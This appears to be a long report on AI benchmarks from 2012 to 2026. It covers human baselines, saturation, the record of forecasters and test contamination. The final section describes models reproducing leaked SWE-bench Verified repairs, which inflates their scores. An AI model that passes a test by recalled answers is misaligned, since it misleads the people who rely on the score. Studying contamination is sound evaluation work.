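Nobody designed these exams to be hard for machines, so they avoid one weakness of most benchmarks, but OpenAI still chose which ones to report. The exams also can't be used to measure how soon after release a benchmark's human baseline is passed. The LSAT, the American law school admissions test, dates from 1948, so its interval would be 75 years.

GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise, drew the most attention. It scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) accepted the score for the sake of argument and checked the percentile. The 90th percentile appeared to be based on people who took the exam in February, who are weaker on average because many have already failed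 in July. Martínez compared the same score with other groups.

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th | – |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4 would still have passed in every state that uses this exam. But it was average among people who qualified as lawyers, and well below average on the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's work. Martínez also doubted the marking of the essays, which would make even these percentiles uncertain. OpenAI's claim about the bar exam wrongly made a typical new lawyer's performance look exceptional, only because it used a different comparison group.

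### How many crossings a year

A Stanford HAI chart tracks eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025, showing each year's best AI score as a percentage of the human baseline. On this scale, GPQA Diamond is at 115% (an AI score of 93 against a human baseline of 81.2) and OSWorld is at 92%. By early 2026, AI systems were still below the human baseline on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the best model scored 88.2% and the best human expert 88.6%. AI systems had matched or passed people on nearly all the other benchmarks in the chart.

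Eleven benchmarks passed over 14 years average less than one crossing a year. The table of nine benchmarks above has ten crossings in eleven years, and never more than two in one year. The record supports calling crossings "routine" if that means AI systems eventually pass some human baseline on nearly every famous test that has one. All eight benchmarks in the table with a human baseline had at least one crossing by the end of 2026. If "routine" means dozens of crossings every year, the only evidence so far is GPT-4's exam results, which one company reported on one day.

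The number of human baselines passed must be larger than these charts suggest, because they cover only famous tests. Nobody has a complete list. The closest is *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which has data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. A large fraction of them quickly approached saturation, but many others were never widely used. A benchmark that hardly anyone runs will have no recorded score above the human baseline, however easy it might be for current models.

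The success rate is also biased by the use of famous benchmarks. Researchers keep using a test while models are making progress on it, and news outlets report on it when a model does well. A test on which scores never improve attracts fewer papers and may be forgotten. The eight out of eight in the table is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for benchmarks in general. An unbiased count would follow every test published in a given year with a properly measured human baseline, though it would still leave out most benchmarks, which have no human baseline.

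### Have the intervals become shorter?

Models passed the human baselines on the next three benchmarks after ImageNet in 19, 14 and 20 months, about 18 on average. For the benchmarks of 2020 to 2024, whether this interval grew or shrank depends on which human baseline is used. With the higher baselines, MMLU, GPQA Diamond and OSWorld took 39, 13 and 23 months, an average of 25. With the lower ones, they took 0, 10 and 23 months, an average of 11.

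The drop from nearly five years for ImageNet to 19 months for SQuAD is also partly an artefact of when human performance was measured. ImageNet had no human baseline for its first four years, and a network beat the baseline within months after human error was first measured in 2014.

ARC-AGI-3 is the best single piece of evidence that models are passing human baselines faster. GPT-6 Astra passed its human baseline six months after the benchmark was released. However, it did so with the Provider Adapter harness, and no model had matched that result with the Standard harness by December 2026.

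A list that contains only completed crossings will show shorter intervals for newer tests, even when nothing about AI progress has changed. A much longer list could have the same problem. A test from January 2025 is 24 months old at the end of December 2026, so it can be on the list only if AI systems passed it within 24 months. If they will need 40 months, it isn't on the list yet. A test from 2018 can be on the list with an interval of up to eight or nine years. Statisticians call this right-censoring. It also occurs in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study.

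The benchmarks in the table show how large the effect can be. The completed intervals since 2016, using the higher baselines, are 13, 14, 19, 20, 23 and 39 months. Suppose six new tests with these intervals come out on each of the dates below, and an observer counts the crossings at the end of 2026.

| Release date of the six tests | Age at the end of 2026 | Tests passed by then | Average interval of those passed |
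| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023 | 48 months | 6 | 21.3 months |
| January 2025 | 24 months | 5 | 17.8 months |
| July 2025 | 18 months | 2 | 13.5 months |
| January 2026 | 12 months | 0 | – |

The average falls by more than a third even though AI systems take exactly the same time to pass each set of tests, so the observer would see a strong trend that did not exist.

To avoid this, the count has to include tests that AI systems have not passed. One simple method is to calculate the share of tests that AI systems passed within a fixed period after release, such as 24 months. This excludes tests less than 24 months old, even those already passed. For benchmarks released between 2016 and 2019, the share is three out of three. For those released between 2020 and 2024, again with the higher baselines, it is two out of three, because MMLU took 39 months. ARC-AGI-2 will not be old enough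 to count until March 2027. Three tests per period are far too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that the interval has been shrinking.

### Designers choose how far ahead to aim

Benchmark designers also influence the interval, because most of them, like SuperGLUE's, aim a little beyond the best current systems. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, gave each proposed question to leading AI models, and human experts reviewed it only if the models had failed. The first scores were below 10%, as expected for a test built from questions that models had got wrong.

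If designers build tests on which AI systems start closer to the human baseline, the systems will pass it sooner even if they improve no faster. If scores rise by two points a month, AI systems that start 40 points below the baseline reach it in 20 months, and those that start 20 points below reach it in 10. Dividing the starting gap by the time taken to close it gives the average rate of progress, which can be compared across tests with different starting gaps.

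| Benchmark | Best AI score at the start | Human baseline | Gap in points | Months | Points per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 28.2% | 5.1% | 23 | nearly 60 | 0.4 |
| SuperGLUE | about 70 | 89.8 | about 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| MMLU, experts | 48.9% | 89.8% | 41 | 39 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 81.2% | 42 | 13 | 3.3 |
| OSWorld | about 12% | 72.4% | 60 | about 23 | 2.6 |

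Systems took about as long to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE as on OSWorld, but they had three times as far to go on OSWorld. At the pace of improvement on SuperGLUE, they would have taken 42 months to pass the baseline on GPQA Diamond instead of 13. So AI systems may well have been improving faster while the time they took to pass each baseline stayed about the same, because designers responded by making harder tests.

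These figures are only suggestive, since a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, is better evidence that progress sped up after April 2024. The time from a benchmark's release to an AI system passing its human baseline is a poor measure of the speed of progress, because it depends on what the benchmark's designers expected AI systems to do as well as on what the systems did.

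### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

A study of saturation can include many more tests than a count of crossings, because it does not need human baselines. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met some other conditions, then added more to cover missing types of test, such as multilingual ones.

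Their index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. It asks whether the difference is large compared with the chance variation one would expect on a test with n questions:

noise = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five systems have identical scores (R = 0), 0.37 if the gap equals the noise, and 0.02 if the gap is twice the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high.

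| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Saturation index | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | high |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | low |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 15 had a high index and 14 had a very high one, so nearly half of the tests that developers like to report did little to separate the leading systems.

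The exact value of the index depends heavily on one choice in its formula. The usual formula for noise divides by the number of questions, n, but the index divides by the square root of n. This was meant to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were only 22. The best score on that benchmark was 99.2% and the fifth best was 98.2%. Using the square root gives noise of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, while the usual formula gives noise of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which counts as low.

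Akhtar and colleagues tested this for all 60 benchmarks. Only 18% stayed at the same level under the usual formula, although the overall order changed little. The study is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but a much weaker guide to how many are saturated. The order is also flawed because the index ignores how high the scores are. The best systems scored only about 79% on LiveBench, which the researchers describe as stagnation. LiveBench still counts among the 29, so the best systems must have been bunched together near the top on fewer than 29 benchmarks.

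The study found that older benchmarks had higher saturation rates, as its abstract mentions, but it describes the trend as modest and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. In a combined analysis of many factors, age and the number of questions were among the most consistent predictors. However, the formula for the index includes the number of questions, and more questions mean less noise and a lower index, so part of the relationship between the number of questions and the index is automatic.

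Old benchmarks were only slightly more saturated than new ones. If benchmarks saturated gradually over five or six years, the gap should be much larger, so the result suggests that many popular tests saturate within two years and many of the rest stay unsaturated for much longer. The study can't show whether saturation has sped up, because it measured every benchmark at one time. That would require knowing how saturated the tests of 2018 were when they were two years old. The sample was also less likely to include benchmarks that developers stopped using before 2022, which probably makes old tests look more durable than they were.

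Most features that designers hope will protect a test from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Keeping questions private also made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks did so, too few to say much. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests resisted saturation somewhat better than others of similar age, which is the study's most useful hint for designers.

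### Weak, missing and expensive human baselines

Most human baselines are poor, which makes it uncertain whether the models that pass them are better than people. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines using a checklist of good practice, which covers, for example, who the people were, how many took part and whether they worked under the same conditions as the AI. They concluded that researchers neither measure human performance carefully enough nor describe their methods well enough to support reliable claims that AI is better than people.

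On LongBench v2, a test of understanding very long documents, the best model scored 57.7% and human experts scored 53.7%, according to Stanford HAI. However, the experts had only 15 minutes per question, and some of the documents would take hours to read. The comparison is fair for someone who needs an answer within 15 minutes, but it is weak evidence of whether the model or the experts understand long documents better.

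A good human baseline costs far more than it used to because AI systems now do longer tasks. ImageNet's baseline took one annotator about 25 hours of labelling. A benchmark for today's best agents might need 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. If two people attempted every task, the human baseline alone would take 3,200 hours and cost $960,000 at $300 an hour. The work also takes months, and models may improve enough in that time to pass the test before it is published. Using fewer people or shorter tasks would reduce the cost, but it would make the baseline less reliable or the test too easy.

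Many benchmark designers now omit a human baseline. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on specialised subjects, and no one person could be an expert in all of them. The best score rose to 38.3% by the end of 2025. In September 2026 its makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores are not comparable with the 38.3% because the questions are different. They also cannot count as passing a human baseline, because the test has none. Alibaba, the fourth company in the ranking, scored 44.9%, so the test still separates companies very well.

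FrontierMath also belongs in a separate category, because Epoch AI's human scores do not cover Tier 4, its hardest group of problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and 31.3% at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. QbitAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A count of crossings therefore leaves out one of the fastest rises on record, from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

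Organisations that compare AI models replace their tests in response. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a widely used index that, in its fifth version, combines nine tests. The company lists 14 others as "legacy" evaluations, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest and the original Humanity's Last Exam, which was out of the index less than two years after its release. Being on the list doesn't prove that a test was saturated, since several were replaced by a newer version or a harder selection of questions. For example, Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, went from version 2.1 to version 4.0.

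### Tests that AI systems had not passed

People still lead on only a few tests, and many of those leads are based on old scores. In results from December 2026, people clearly lead only on the two ARC benchmarks, and both leads depend on how performance is measured. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry scored 91.25%, against a pooled human score of 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, a gap remains only with the Standard harness.

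Reading an analogue clock is a more surprising weakness. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs, and Stanford HAI reports that people read the time correctly about 90% of the time. GPT-5.4, the best model in March 2026, scored 50.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%, although it solved more than 65% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 at about the same time. People's wrong answers were typically off by three minutes, while the models' were off by one to three hours. In one study, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved on familiar styles but still failed on photographs and on clocks with unusual hands. Much stronger models have come out since March, so the gap may have narrowed.

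Other apparent gaps are even less certain. On WebArena, which tests the use of websites, the best system in early 2026 scored 74.3% and people scored 78.2%. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps, the figures were 74.5% and 92%, but the AI score dates from September 2025. OSWorld had a gap of six points in the same survey, and GPT-5.4's reported score would have closed it within weeks. On Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, Stanford HAI found no model that matched the human score of 74.4%, but nobody had entered the leading models of late 2025 on that leaderboard, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was in second place.

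The largest gap is in physical work. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a simulation in which a robot arm handles objects under controlled conditions, but at only 12% of household tasks. Few researchers have measured how well people do such tasks, because everyone assumes they would succeed.

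## What forecasters expected of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

If AI systems pass human baselines routinely, good forecasters should be able to predict the scores. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts and later compared them with the actual scores. Most forecasts from 2021 and 2022 were far too low. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer, although an expert panel surveyed late that year gave forecasts for one test that soon proved far too low.

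### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. His group had helped create MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results.

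| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecast ranges. When the contest began, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH, and the forecasters did not expect a score of 50% until 2025, a pace Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast.

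The size of the forecast error on MATH was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But forecasters would still have been surprised the next day, and the error on MMLU would have been the same.

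Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that by 2026 a model would score above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

Steinhardt entered the next round himself, forecasting in July 2022 what scores would be in June 2023. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result still fell far outside their range.

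Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had expected larger models to score higher on MATH, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data and had overlooked that the next record-holder might use less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. He had correctly expected general improvements in language models to raise MMLU scores.

On Metaculus, the median forecast for the MMLU question was 86.6%, with the middle half of the forecast between 85.6% and 87.9%, and the result was 86.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and forecasters can update until a question closes, so they may have already known the answer rather than predicted it.

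### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers and gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

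| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On these probabilities, the experts should have expected about one of the four results to happen, and the superforecasters fewer than one. All four happened. The results are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, but it matches the misses in Steinhardt's contest.

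The superforecasters had particular trouble predicting MATH scores. Many made their first forecasts without considering Minerva, and the 95th percentile of those forecasts for 2024 was 55%. They later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt still ranked the superforecasters below the AI experts.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, including the price of hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

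### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast several scores for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents expected fast progress, and most were fairly new to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. The last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the result.

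| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

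On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

These forecasts were good. The ranges held about 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate, though five related results aren't enough to prove that the group was well calibrated. The FrontierMath match was partly luck, because the starting score came from OpenAI's own test and the result came from Epoch AI's, where o3 scored no more than 18.7%.

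Epoch AI first listed an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The corrected score is only 0.2 points above the students' 72.4% baseline, but it would move the date when that baseline was first passed from spring 2026 to the end of 2025.

### Experts fall behind again

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more.

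The forecasts did miss, but the score that shows this comes from a set of only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Institute's post. The four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and the benchmark's makers change the problems, so a later model could score lower on a newer set. The experts also disagreed with one another, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

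In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made her own forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast for time horizons was much too low. At that point, the best model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and progress was already faster than that trend. She also forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, in line with the existing trend.

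### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research, after which progress speeds up sharply. The group later estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved the group's expected dates slightly earlier.

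Other forecasters have overestimated scores on individual tests. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% in 2025 and thought even 75% reasonable. The balance between overestimates and underestimates may have been different before 2021. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress too soon.

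### Why people who expect progress still miss

Scores often follow an S-curve, so a small error in timing can produce a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a score rises from 12% to 50% in one year and to 88% in the next. A forecaster who knows the shape of the curve but places it half a year too late would predict 5%, 27% and 73% for those three dates, which is too low by 7, 23 and 15 points. Some AI Digest respondents made the opposite mistake and forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. They expected the score, already on the steep part of the curve, to keep climbing to around 90%, but it reached only 80.9%.

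New training methods can also change the trend in scores, as Minerva did on MATH. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Forecasters can overreact once a jump is public. Before o3, the median FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above.

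Forecasters also have to guess which companies will run a test and which results will count. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because those would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. This probably helped make their forecast 20 points too low. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a rival model might have scored higher if someone had tested it. Steinhardt's contest excluded a method that would have added about 10 points on MATH, because the method used training data the rules didn't allow.

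### Extrapolation against judgement

Forecasters predicted progress on OSWorld clearly better than simple extrapolation did, though a trend drawn through two points is a weak baseline. The best AI score was about 12% when the benchmark came out in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. A straight line through the two scores reaches 42% by the end of 2025, and an S-curve reaches 52%. The median respondent predicted 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%.

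In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and then an S-curve from that rating to each benchmark score.

| Benchmark | Fitted trend | Median of AI Digest survey | Result |
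| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two, the trend was slightly closer than the survey and missed in the same direction. On RE-Bench, the survey was far more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because the available scores came from testers who had made little effort to get the best out of the models. Most of their data also came from models built before reasoning training, whereas many survey respondents knew about o3. Models reached the human expert baseline on RE-Bench about a year before Pimpale and colleagues' central date of December 2026, which had a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

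Extrapolation had a better record in the 2022 tournament. Individual forecasters did worse than a rule that continued the current trend, and even their combined median did not beat it. But these results cover all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events or slow-moving quantities that favour simple rules.

Superforecasters predicted when AI would match their own performance on ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on predictions about real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend in scores to parity in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Later in 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters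 on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with old human forecasts on different questions. The Institute has to adjust for the difference statistically, and the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. This is a fair objection to the claim of parity, but it doesn't make the slower forecast right, because that forecast was about the same benchmark score.

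### Why good scores say little about dates

Forecasters who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AI will match people across most work. Half the AI Digest respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, but AI Digest's is no easier to meet.

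Past accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement. AI Digest respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. A person may expect high scores soon and still think benchmarks leave out most of what makes workers useful. The AI Digest group predicted scores well but expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

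Broad milestones are also harder to judge than scores. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders can only estimate what it would do. Even a narrower claim can be hard to settle. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra revisits her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had thought the prediction was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

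*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. Results so far from the 2022 tournament give little reason to expect a strong link between short-term and longer-term accuracy, but they cover only short periods. More of that tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

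## Leaked questions, faulty tests and training aimed at the test, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters can predict a benchmark score accurately even when the score misrepresents the model's ability. Many models have seen test questions during training. Developers can also train a model for one kind of test, or try many versions and publish only the best result. These all raise scores. Some tests have faulty answer keys that count correct answers as wrong, which usually lowers scores.

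### Questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. It is mostly accidental, because developers train on text from the public web, where people post benchmarks and their solutions. Before training, developers usually delete text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this misses reworded questions. The shortcuts in early reading tests were a different problem, because systems learned them without seeing the test questions.

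Researchers can detect contamination directly by writing new questions that match the old ones and seeing whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from AI. The researchers discarded those with disputed answers, matched the rest to GSM8K in difficulty and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205, which they called GSM1k.

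The new problems closely matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older language models, whose training data came from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the models from the French company Mistral lost points, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. A score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 8 points but could easily explain one or two. Even the affected models could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

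The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough not to need leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Researchers can also look for contamination by measuring the probability a model gives to the exact text of the old questions, because this tends to be higher if the model has read them. In the GSM1k study, models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on the new problems, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the old questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that GSM8K's solutions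 reached the model indirectly through this grader.

Two later studies differ on the size of the effect. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on GSM8K questions with the numbers changed. With the mildest changes, logical errors rose by 6 points for Google's small Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B and only about 1 point for GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other small models did slightly better on the altered questions. *DCR* (2025) estimates how contaminated each model is and reduces its score in proportion, which lowers Qwen 2.5 7B from 59.5% to 38.0%. The 1-point figure is more believable because it comes from testing the model on altered questions, while *DCR*'s reduction assumes that the score would fall in line with the contamination estimate. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

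Keeping questions private is the usual defence, although Akhtar and colleagues found no clear effect on saturation in a sample with only four private tests. It is also hard to keep a test fully private. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run the models and trust those companies not to train on the questions.

The best evidence of leaks in leading models comes from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check its repair. The original programmers' repairs are public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. On some tasks GPT-5.2,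 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to give the repair and its line numbers. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model remembered, so these examples prove that leaks occurred but not how much they raised scores.

### How a faulty answer key caps an honest score

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. Someone who knows every answer scores only 90%. An expert who knows 95% of the answers scores 85.5%. A model that knows 93% should score 83.7%, but if it has seen the key and repeats 30 of the wrong answers, it scores 86.7% and passes the expert. In general,

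score = (1 − f) × h + f × g

where f is the share of faulty questions, h is the success rate on the sound ones, and g is how often the model gives the answer that the faulty key wants. Without a leak, g should be close to zero, so an honest score can't be much higher than 1 − f. A higher score suggests leakage, though lucky guesses and mistakes by the people who checked the key can also cause it.

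OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

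With 82 faulty tasks out of 500, the cap is 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was below the cap but could still include leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. The last gains on this benchmark are therefore poor evidence of better programming.

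SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up test, since three developers had checked each of 1,699 original tasks before OpenAI selected the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks had errors. The 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty are 16.4% of the total, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

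OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, one by AI agents with a human researcher and one by engineers, which reached similar results. Some faulty tests accept incomplete fixes, which makes a task too easy but doesn't lower the highest possible score.

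| | AI-assisted review | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Tests that accept incomplete repairs | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Cap on an honest score | 76.7% | 75.3% |
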